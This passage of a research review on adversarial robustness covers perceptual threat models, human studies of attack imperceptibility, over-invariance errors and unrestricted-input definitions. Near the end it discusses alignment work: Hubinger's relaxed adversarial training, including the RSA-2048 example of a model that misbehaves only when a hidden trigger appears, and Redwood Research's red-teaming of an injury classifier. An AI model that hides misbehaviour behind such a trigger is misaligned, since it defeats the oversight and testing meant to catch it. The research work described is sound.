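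Perceptual training did at least as well against the combination as training directly on all four attacks, and took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the better perceptual network was 32.5% accurate against five attacks together, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained on norm-bounded or other narrow attacks.

Despite the gain in breadth, the AlexNet version was about 15 points less accurate than ℓ∞ training on ordinary images, and about 20 points less accurate under ℓ∞ attack. Both perceptual networks also misclassified most images when attacked within the kind of ball they were trained on, so a more realistic allowed set did not make the min-max problem easier to solve.

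### Threat that depends on direction and place

A norm treats a perturbation of a given size the same way wherever it points and whichever image it alters. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, drop both features. They measure how far a change moves an image towards another class, and call the result its projected displacement:

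threat(x, δ) = max over u of max(0, δ·u) / g(x, u)

Each u is an unsafe direction, a vector of length 1 along which a large enough step changes the correct label. The product δ·u is how far δ moves the image in that direction, and g(x, u) is the distance from x to the class boundary in the same direction. A threat of 1 means that δ covers the whole distance to the boundary in at least one unsafe direction.

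Nobody knows where the true boundaries are, so the practical version estimates them from training images. It draws arrows from x to 50 representative images from each of the other classes and, by default, places the boundary halfway along each arrow.

For example, if an image has only two pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5), and there is a single image of another class at (0.8, 0.5), then the arrow u is (1, 0), the two images are 0.6 apart, and the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.3.

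- The change (0.3, 0) has a threat of 0.3/0.3 = 1.
- The change (0, 0.3) is just as large in every norm but has a threat of 0.
- The change (0.15, −0.4) is longer in ℓ2 than either of them, at about 0.43, but has a threat of only 0.5.

Muthukumar and colleagues similarly compared four alterations of a photograph of a rose hip, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. The threat was 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change that turned the picture into something else. The ranking is sensible, but a cutoff of 1 would exclude the blurred picture, which still shows a rose hip.

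They also applied 150 combinations of corruption type and severity to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Many harmless corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ as the difference between two photographs of different classes, so no ℓ∞ bound could separate harmless corruptions from class differences. Projected displacement and DreamSim, a neural distance tuned on human judgements, both separated them in most cases. Projected displacement needs no pretrained network. Each arrow sets one simple limit on δ, so standard attacks can project back into the allowed set.

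When they combined the new limit with an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, the accuracy of the best ImageNet network they tested rose from 25% to 32%. The 32% may be too high, because they ran AutoAttack for the ordinary ball and then moved its results into the smaller set. They note that an attack designed for the new limit could be stronger.

The estimate can also miss dangerous changes, because the chosen training images reveal only some of the unsafe directions. A dangerous perturbation can have a low estimated threat if no chosen image lies in its direction.

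### Asking people directly

Some attacks do not use norms, but recolour a picture or redraw parts of it with an image generator. Their designers have often claimed that people will not notice the changes. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) built a procedure for testing such claims and applied it to six attacks, with 346 participants in total.

Each participant first passed a test for colour blindness and showed that they could recognise edited images. They then rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six further items were attention checks.

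SCOOTER's statistical test requires positive evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by no more than 0.2. Most studies instead look for a difference, but finding none could just mean that the study had too few participants.

All six attacks failed. The success rate in the table is the share of photographs on which an attack fooled an ImageNet network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255.

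| Attack | Method | Success rate | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts all colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Image generator | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Image generator | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Image generator | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

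Even AdvPP, the least noticeable attack, had a gap of 1.11, more than five times the permitted margin, and it rarely fooled the network. Natural Color Fool nearly always fooled the network, but participants spotted its changes most easily.

Automatic measures were a poor substitute for the participants' ratings. A combined score from eight standard image metrics ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people rated it the most obviously modified. Even the best metric's scores for individual images rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o flagged most images from five of the attacks but only 29% of those from AdvPP. A study with people costs about £215 per attack, which is affordable for a final check but not for every step of a training run.

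The test is stricter than everyday viewing because participants knew that some pictures were modified and were looking for signs of it. The attacks may also have needed larger changes because the network was robust. Participants judged whether a picture had been altered, not what it showed. They could notice that a lizard was strangely coloured and still recognise it as a lizard, so detecting an alteration does not show whether the label changed.

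### An aligned distance would solve classification

These proposals all approximate human judgement, and Tramèr and colleagues explain why a perfect replacement is out of reach. Let O(x) again be the label that people give to x. They call a distance aligned with O if images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes:

if O(x) = O(x₁) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

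If this fails for some x, x₁ and x₂, any ball around x large enough to contain x₁, the harmless variant of x, also contains x₂, which has a different label.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people.

1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Choose one labelled example from each class. To classify a new image q, measure its distance to each example and return the label of the nearest. One of the examples has the same label as q, and by alignment it is closer to q than all the others, so the answer is always right.
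2. Suppose instead that we have a perfect classifier f. Define dist(x, x′) as 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Images of the same class are then at distance 0 and images of different classes at distance 1, so the distance is aligned.

With an aligned distance, ten labelled pictures would be enough to classify every CIFAR-10 image perfectly, so building such a distance would make adversarial training unnecessary. Similarly, the exact version of projected displacement guarantees that a change with a threat below 1 preserves the label, but computing it requires the true class boundaries, which a perfect classifier would already provide.

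Imperfect distances can still be useful despite the lemma. Alignment is stricter than imperceptibility, because it requires every pair of cat images to be closer together than any cat image and dog image. But to a person, a photograph of a cat looks more like the same photograph with the cat's face retouched into a dog's than like a photograph of a different cat in another room. Adversarial training needs only a region around each image in which the label stays the same. A small enough norm ball usually provides that, and a better distance would let the region include more harmless changes before it reached a harmful one.

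Partial progress of this kind does not require solving classification first. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS tracked human judgements better than ℓ2 did even when its network had random, untrained parameters.

Whether the improvement is worth the trouble depends on the use. Wang and Bovik say squared error has lasted because it has no settings to choose, takes little computation, is easy to optimise, and lets researchers compare their results with everyone else's. Norm balls have similar advantages. Membership in an LPIPS ball, by contrast, depends on which network computes the distance, and Muthukumar and colleagues point out that neural distances are open to adversarial attack. The images behind the correlation of 0.94 came from attacks designed to fool classifiers, whereas Sharif and colleagues had tested norms more severely by searching within a fixed distance for pictures that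 would mislead people. A distance can match human judgement well on average and still fail that test.

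## The over-invariance critique: models that ignore changes that matter

A network trained to give the same answer under small input changes can still give the old label when a change makes the picture show something else. Some critics argue that the bounded definition of robustness overlooks this mistake, and that training for robustness within that bound makes it more common.

### Different pictures, identical outputs

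In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how much of a picture a network can ignore. They built an ImageNet classifier that is invertible, meaning that its last layer contains enough information to reconstruct the input exactly. The class probabilities depend on only 1,000 of the numbers in that layer. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, similar to that of ordinary networks.

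They took the 1,000 class numbers from one photograph and the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They could pair almost any content with any output this way. A gradient-based version of the attack had the same effect on a standard, non-invertible network.

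All these networks had ordinary training, so adversarial training cannot be the only cause of over-invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which does little to make a network learn more features once a few predict the label. To test this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that revealed the digit's class. A standard network made no errors on digits with the pixel but misclassified 73.8% of them when it was missing.

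Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the class from the unused numbers, and trains the main network to remove class information from those numbers. On the digits without the pixel, this reduced the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%.

### Two ways to be wrong

Tramèr and colleagues, including Jacobsen and Behrmann, applied this idea to perturbations within the norm ball. Suppose a classifier f labels x correctly and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. As before, O is the label people give.

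- A sensitivity error occurs when f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), although O(x + δ) = O(x).
- An over-invariance error occurs when f(x + δ) = f(x), although people give x + δ a different label from x.

An altered image that people cannot label does not count as an over-invariance error. Robust accuracy uses the original label, so it counts every over-invariance error as a success.

The bound matters for both definitions. Without it, an attacker could replace an 8 with any other digit that the network already misreads as an 8. Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that if changes can be any size, the same misclassified image can illustrate either error, depending on which image the attacker started from.

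*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one defect causes both errors. The task is to say which of two spheres a point in 500 dimensions lies on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. It gets nearly every test point right.

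An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere and shift enough of its length into the ignored coordinates that the classifier labels it "inner". This is a sensitivity error, because the point stays on the outer sphere. The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and lengthen it in the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner", which is now an over-invariance error. Sensitivity attacks on points of the inner sphere would never reveal this defect.

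### Why no radius prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues argue that when a distance disagrees with people about which images belong together, every radius leaves room for one error or the other. (A distance that never disagreed would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.) They write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a new human label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : people give x + δ a label other than y }

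In Goodfellow's example, an MNIST 7 is at an ℓ2 distance of 3.21 from a 9 and at a distance of 7 from a noisy but readable copy of itself. If no image closer than the 9 changes the label, ε*(x) is 3.21.

- With a radius of 3, the ball leaves out the noisy 7, and the network may misread it.
- With a radius of 8, the ball contains the 9, and a network that keeps its answer throughout the ball must call it a 7.
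- With a radius of 5, both problems occur, because the ball contains the 9 and leaves out the noisy 7.

The argument is stronger for large radii than for small ones. A network that meets the requirement at a radius above ε*(x) must be wrong on some input. At a smaller radius, the requirement doesn't protect the noisy 7, but the network might still read it correctly. The argument therefore proves that small radii are insufficient, but a claim that they do harm needs experimental evidence.

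### Making a 3 out of an 8

Tramèr and colleagues needed altered digits that people would read differently. Their automated ℓ0 attack works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate, shift, slant and resize the training digits slightly to find the one that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two digits differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
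4. Copy different combinations of clusters onto the 8, and use an image generator to score which result looks most like a real 3.

The scoring step halves the number of changed pixels on average. Successful examples differ from the original in about 26 of 784 pixels. The ℓ∞ attack is simpler and moves every pixel's value as far towards the target digit as ε allows. Neither attack uses the classifiers under test, so the same images can test any model. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

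Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. Their judgements were reliable on unaltered digits, since everyone agreed on 98 of the 100.

| Limit on the change | Method | Human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
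| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Some of these figures may be slightly high. For the ℓ0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 images. The 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55, and 14 instead of 21 for the automated attack at 0.3. The larger numbers probably include images whose most common new label fell short of 70% agreement.

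The difference between 37% and 88% at a radius of 0.4 is more important, because it means the automated search missed most of the label changes that a person with an image editor could find. The search's failure on a digit is therefore poor evidence that the ball around that digit contains no label changes.

### Whether the models noticed

The next table covers only the automated examples that changed the human label. It shows how often each of five models gave the new label, next to the model's ordinary robust accuracy, which is measured against the original label.

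| Model | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ0 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, ℓ2 2.0 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

ABS classifies a digit by checking how well a learned model of each class can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. All five models labelled 99% of unaltered digits correctly. The two models most robust in ℓ∞ never agreed with people on the ℓ∞ examples at 0.3. Agreement was higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to change the model's answer too.

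The samples are small. Only 21 of the automated examples at 0.3 changed the human label, so the 33% figure represents about seven images. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. The 2019 paper used a different one, which agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 examples and none of the ℓ∞ ones, making it no better than ABS.

A fairer comparison keeps the network's design fixed and varies only the training radius. When Tramèr and colleagues did this, networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often, and even training below 0.1 made a network worse than an undefended one. Training also increased over-invariance errors at perturbation sizes where it provided almost no robustness. A network trained at 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly under a PGD attack at 0.3, yet it still made more over-invariance errors than the undefended network on digits altered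 by 0.3 or more.

Another group repeated the basic result in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023), which tested a network on hand-made digits from the earlier study. Adversarial training at 0.3 raised the network's robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its agreement with people on those digits from 80.0% to 57.9%.

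A simple classifier from the 2019 paper suggests how this can happen. Before classifying a digit, it turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and the rest black. This step resembles the thresholds that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had learned, and it makes the classifier very robust in ℓ∞. But it also removes grey strokes that people can see, so when those strokes make a "1" look like a "4" to people, the thresholded image is still the same "1".

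### A correct proof about the wrong label

The same objection applies to certified models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the developers of TRADES) had published an MNIST network that provably keeps the correct original label on 87% of test digits under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on all 100 of their automated examples at that radius, including those that had not changed the human label. The network gave the original label on 96% of them, but its label matched the human label on only 63% (60% in Tramèr and colleagues' introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, its label matched the human one on 12%.

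We would expect these two figures from a model that never changes its answer. People changed their label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so the old label was still right for 63% and 12%. The proof is correct, and the network behaves as proven.

If the 50 hand-altered digits are typical, 88% of test digits have a version within the ball that people read differently. The network has a certified answer for 87% of test digits, so at least 75% are in both groups, and for each of those, certification guarantees an over-invariance error. A classifier that always agreed with people could be certified on at most 12% of the digits at this radius.

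Robustness has a similar limit in text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers detectors of unsafe text whose verdicts provably stay the same when up to a certain number of words change. If removing two words makes an unsafe text harmless, a correct detector's verdict can be constant only up to one change. If the guarantee covered two or more changes, the detector would still label the text unsafe after those words were removed.

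### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues use a small mathematical model to explain how a network can learn to ignore changes that matter and still score well on ordinary test images. In the model, a dataset contains features that predict the label better than they do in the real world.

Each example has a true class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, so it is always 0.5 or −0.5, and people label the example by its sign. The second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1, and it equals z with probability

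(1 + 1/k) / 2

Outside the dataset, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, which makes it nearly useless. But people who assemble datasets leave out odd cases, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

Now compare two classifiers on the cleaned data, with an attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.99.

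- The classifier that uses the sign of x₂ has a robust accuracy of about 99%, because a change of 0.99 cannot move a value of +1 or −1 past zero.
- The classifier that uses the sign of x₁ always agrees with people. But any change larger than 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, so its robust accuracy is 0%.

Suppose an example has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1. If the attacker lowers x₁ by 0.6, to −0.1, people label the example −1. The classifier that uses x₂ still outputs +1, which is wrong, but the benchmark counts this as correct. At a radius of 0.49, where the label cannot change, the classifier that uses x₁ would score 100%.

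The model also has many faint features that an attacker can reverse with tiny changes, and these cause sensitivity errors in an ordinary classifier. So the same cleaned dataset can lead to both kinds of error.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels in a digit as a real example of an overly robust feature. This number is presumably a poor guide to whether handwriting in general shows an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive, and it remains so after a change of 0.4 per pixel. MNIST digits are also centred and straightened, and the dataset may contain nothing like the study's altered digits, however large it grows, so ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the problem.

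### Beyond handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness in large balls. They expected the same trade-off in other datasets once models became robust enough. Whether it appears in photographs depends largely on whether balls of the usual size contain images with a different label, and the standard CIFAR-10 radius is only about a tenth of the 0.3 used on MNIST.

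Over-invariance is easier to test in language, because swapping words can preserve or reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) attacked two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on tasks that compare a pair of sentences. The correct answer should usually stay the same when words are replaced with synonyms and change when one word is replaced with its antonym. But BERT, for example, still labeled two questions as matching after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them.

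The table gives the attacks' success rates on BERT, for a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial training (A2T) | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Certified training (SAFER) | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced training | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER, which randomly swaps synonyms during training, gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made the model more likely to miss a reversal of meaning. The same happened with RoBERTa, where the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. A2T, however, reduced synonym errors on BERT without increasing antonym errors, so robustness can improve without this trade-off. The antonym figures are somewhat too high, because replacing one word with its antonym does not always change the correct answer.

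One finding on photographs, however, suggests that robust networks ignore less of what people see than ordinary networks do. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the list of numbers in a network's second-to-last layer, called its representation of the image. With an ordinary network, they could alter one photograph almost invisibly until its representation matched that of a different photograph. With a robust network, the representations came close only when the change was far larger than the training radius, and by then the altered photograph resembled the target.

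Tramèr and colleagues reply that the two results concern different things. A classifier reduces its representation to a single label, so the representation can change with the image while the label stays the same. The radii may also matter, because Engstrom and colleagues trained their networks against small perturbations, which rarely change what a photograph shows, whereas the MNIST balls contained many digits whose correct label had changed.

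Later work on photographs leaves the question open. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that leave a network's response unchanged, and reports that those found with robust networks are easier to interpret on average than those found with standard ones. But *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes continuous paths along which a network's confidence hardly changes, even though they connect photographs that look completely different to people. Robust networks had such blind spots well outside the perturbation ball used in training.

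Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack. The attacker must change the image by at least a set amount, and succeeds if the model keeps its original answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard network stayed 100% accurate and almost fully confident as the images became coloured noise. In a pilot study, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered images but only about 8% of the most heavily altered ones, and chose "cannot tell" for 83% of those. An adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 45% was just as easy to attack.

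Most of these images would not count as over-invariance errors under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, because people could not assign them any label. The ℓ2 changes were also up to about 32 times the standard radius. The undefended network failed just as completely, so the experiment gives no evidence that adversarial training causes the problem. It does show that robustness inside the ball offers no protection against this attack.

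### Training on both kinds of change

In the mathematical model, a developer who knew that x₂ was irrelevant could randomise it during training, which would force the network to rely on x₁. Data augmentation does something similar with real images by rotating or shifting them at random. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by training against an attacker who could rotate and shift a digit before adding an ℓ∞ perturbation. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. Robustness at large radii also became harder to learn, as expected if the training images include digits that have really changed class. But the networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

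Another option is to train on label-changing examples. Rauter and colleagues added 500 altered digits, labeled by ten people, to every round of adversarial training. The network reached a robust accuracy of 79% and agreed with people on 71% of the hand-made digits, a compromise between the undefended network (0% and 80%) and the adversarially trained one (88.9% and 57.9%). The method also requires people to label altered images.

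Chen and colleagues avoid that drawback by using a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms, which has no equivalent for images. Their balanced training moves a sentence's representation closer to that of its synonym version and further from that of its antonym version. With this training, BERT resisted both attacks better than it did with ordinary training, although SAFER remained much stronger against the synonym attack.

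Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, use the network's own output as a substitute for human labels, which works only to the extent that this output resembles a person's judgement. They train on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual radius, where some perturbations partly change what a picture shows. Standard PGD training at that radius reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%, which they attribute to training the network to give such pictures their original label. In their method, the target for a strong perturbation is a mixture of the network's output on the original image and its output on an even more heavily altered version. If the network classifies the heavily altered version of a frog picture as a deer, the target moves part of the way towards "deer".

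### A separate radius for each image

Jacobsen and colleagues noticed in 2019 that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than other pairs, which makes it hard to justify a single radius for the whole dataset. Ding, Sharma and colleagues had already proposed a separate radius for each image in *MMA Training* (2018), based on the smallest perturbation that fools the network.

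Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, adjust the radius for each image during training. Each time an image comes up, they attack it at a slightly larger radius than its current one. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the radius grows. If the network fails at both the larger and the current radius, the radius shrinks. Images near a class boundary end up with smaller radii than unmistakable ones.

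The table compares this with a fixed radius, in per cent accuracy.

| Test | Fixed radius | Radius per image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 86.9 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 44.8 | 46.5 |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 51.0 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet, PGD at 4/255 | 50.9 | 61.5 |
| ImageNet, PGD at 16/255 | 35.8 | 22.7 |

Accuracy on unaltered images improved a good deal, as did accuracy under small attacks on ImageNet, but the fixed-radius method was clearly better at the largest radius. These results predate AutoAttack, and *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA training, the method of Ding and colleagues, did no better than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. A related method, *CAT* (2020), also makes the label less certain as the radius grows, on the reasoning that an image near a class boundary should not have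 a target of 100% "cat".

Balaji and colleagues found that the images with small radii often looked ambiguous to them as well, which suggests that the radii reflect real ambiguity. But the rule checks only whether the network's prediction matches the original label. Suppose a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5 and the network still classifies it as a 3. The rule counts this as correct and enlarges the ball, so it gives the largest radii to the images on which the network is most over-invariant.

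Even a rule with access to the human labels would solve only half the problem. It could set each radius just below ε*(x), so that no ball contained an image with a new label. But the distance to the nearest such image would limit the ball in every direction, so Goodfellow's noisy 7 would still be outside it.

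## The alternative of requiring correct behaviour on any input

Any ℓ2 ball around Goodfellow's 7 that includes its noisy copy also includes the nearby 9. Some researchers conclude that it is a mistake to require a constant answer at all. They would require a classifier to be right on every input that has a right answer, whether that means keeping or changing its answer.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

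Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that papers used three different tests to decide whether an altered input x + δ counts as a successful attack. Each test compares the classifier's answer f(x + δ) with something else. In the notation used so far, where O(x) is the correct label of x, they are:

- Prediction change: f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer has changed.
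- Corrupted instance: f(x + δ) ≠ O(x). The answer differs from the original label.
- Error region: f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ). The answer is wrong for the altered input.

Robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance test, and the second term of TRADES penalises prediction change. Only the error-region test guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. The label-preservation assumption, which Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", is that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label. If it holds, the corrupted-instance and error-region tests agree, and the prediction-change test agrees with both whenever the classifier is right about x.

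A one-dimensional example shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the correct label is "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it. The original input is x = 0.48, which is low, and ε = 0.05, so the attacker can choose any input from 0.43 to 0.53. The table covers three classifiers that differ only in where they put the boundary.

| Classifier's boundary | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
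|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (perfect) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.55 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 0.40 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The perfect classifier switches to "high" at 0.5 and therefore fails two of the tests. The classifier with its boundary at 0.55 outputs "low" throughout the ball, so it passes those two tests, but it is wrong at 0.52. The classifier with its boundary at 0.40 outputs "high" throughout the ball, so it is perfectly invariant, but it is wrong about x itself.

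Averaging over many inputs does not fix this. If the inputs are spread evenly over the line, the corrupted-instance test gives the perfect classifier and the 0.55 classifier the same robust accuracy, 90%, because each fails on the inputs within 0.05 of its own boundary. The error-region test gives them 100% and 85%. The 0.55 classifier is wrong between 0.50 and 0.55, and an attacker can move any input between 0.45 and 0.60 into that range. If inputs were rarer around 0.55 than around 0.50, the 0.55 classifier would get the higher corrupted-instance score, even though its boundary is wrong.

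Diochnos and colleagues found much larger gaps in a standard problem from learning theory. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the correct answer is "yes" when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has 10 bits, and the classifier has learned a list with those 10 and 90 others. In a typical string, about 50 of the 100 bits on the learned list are 0. The classifier looks very robust by the prediction-change test, because an attacker has to flip all of those zeros to change its answer from "no" to "yes". But an attacker can cause an actual error with about five flips, by changing only the zeros on the true list. The correct answer is then "yes", and the classifier still answers "no".

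But dropping the fixed label does not make robustness easy. Diochnos and colleagues prove that for random strings of n bits, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n of them can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. Like the similar theorem that Gilmer and colleagues cite, this one does not cover photographs.

The error-region test still limits the attacker to inputs inside a ball. Without that limit, the requirement is that f(x) = O(x) for every x that people can label.

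### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest on these terms. Defenders would submit a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get the model's full code and weights, and could submit any image. A single confident mistake would break the defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

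An image counted only if at least three human judges were all certain that it showed either a bird or a bicycle, but not both. The bird or bicycle had to be real, complete, unobstructed and large in the frame. Models could abstain on any image an attacker sent, but they had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs correctly, so that they could not abstain on everything.

Brown and colleagues chose this task because people find it easy and ordinary networks already solve it on normal photographs, while a hand-coded program probably could not. According to Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, human labelling allowed attackers to submit arbitrary images rather than only slightly modified ones. Labelling was also the bottleneck, so each team could submit only ten images a day, and the organisers needed an appeals process and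 a review board to settle disputes about what a picture showed.

Brown and colleagues began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks: perturbations in an ℓ∞ ball, perturbations in an ℓ2 ball, and small rotations and shifts. They expected some entries to pass without being robust, and wrote one themselves as a demonstration. It added random noise to each image and rounded the network's outputs to 0 or 1, which stopped both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

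The contest's GitHub page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, records the results. An undefended network trained on ImageNet scored 1.6% and 4.0% against the two pixel attacks on the 80% of images where it was most confident. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% against everything in the warm-up. The organisers wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

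It seems they never did. The software index Ecosyste.ms has a copy of that notice dated April 2020. Good First Issue's listing *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, updated in December 2025, gives September 2020 as the date of the last change to the code. So a network beat the fixed attacks, but the contest never measured what it was designed to measure, how long such a network would last against people free to send any picture.

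### Ruling out unacceptable behaviour

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, have a version of the same goal. Paul Christiano, one of Brown's co-authors, proposed training a model against any input on which it would behave unacceptably. Evan Hubinger develops the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

Christiano wants to define "acceptable" so that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and so that requiring acceptable behaviour does not make a hard problem much harder. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. The model therefore has to avoid a certain kind of failure on every input, but it does not always have to be right, much as the contest let a model abstain.

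Ordinary testing gives only weak assurance about rare failures. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in m test cases and will face n more cases of exactly the same kind. If we start with no view about its failure rate, treating every rate as equally likely, the probability of at least one failure is

n / (m + n + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in the next 10,000 cases and about 50% in the next million. To make a failure unlikely, testing would have to cover far more cases than the model will meet in use. The calculation also assumes that test cases and real ones do not differ.

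An adversary that searches for failures could do better, but there are some it cannot find. Hubinger uses an example of Christiano's involving RSA-2048, a huge published number that is the product of two primes nobody has yet found. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. Checking an input for them is easy because it only requires multiplication, but an adversary cannot construct such an input during training without factoring the number. If someone later publishes the factors, an input containing them could make the deployed model misbehave.

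Christiano's answer is to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. Hubinger multiplies that estimate by the probability that such an input will turn up in use. If such an input has a 1% chance of turning up and the model would then behave unacceptably half the time, the penalty reflects a risk of 0.5%.

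The overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can write down, so it has to infer the model's behaviour from its internal workings. Hubinger also wants the overseer to be an enhanced version of the model it oversees, with people involved at least at the start. This raises the worry that an unacceptable model would produce an unacceptable overseer. These are research proposals, and Hubinger reports no experiments.

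### Stories without injuries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried requiring correct behaviour on any input in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. Christiano had suggested the project, which was carried out at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. A language model continued short pieces of fiction by one sentence, and a separate classifier had to reject every continuation in which someone got hurt. Attackers could write any text they liked.

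The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story fragments. They then had contractors write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, used a language model to paraphrase these, and gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled all the resulting text, and the researchers retrained the classifier on it. In use, the classifier rejected any text it gave more than about a 0.18% probability of injury. Even with this strict threshold, readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones.

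| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find an attack by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find an attack with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
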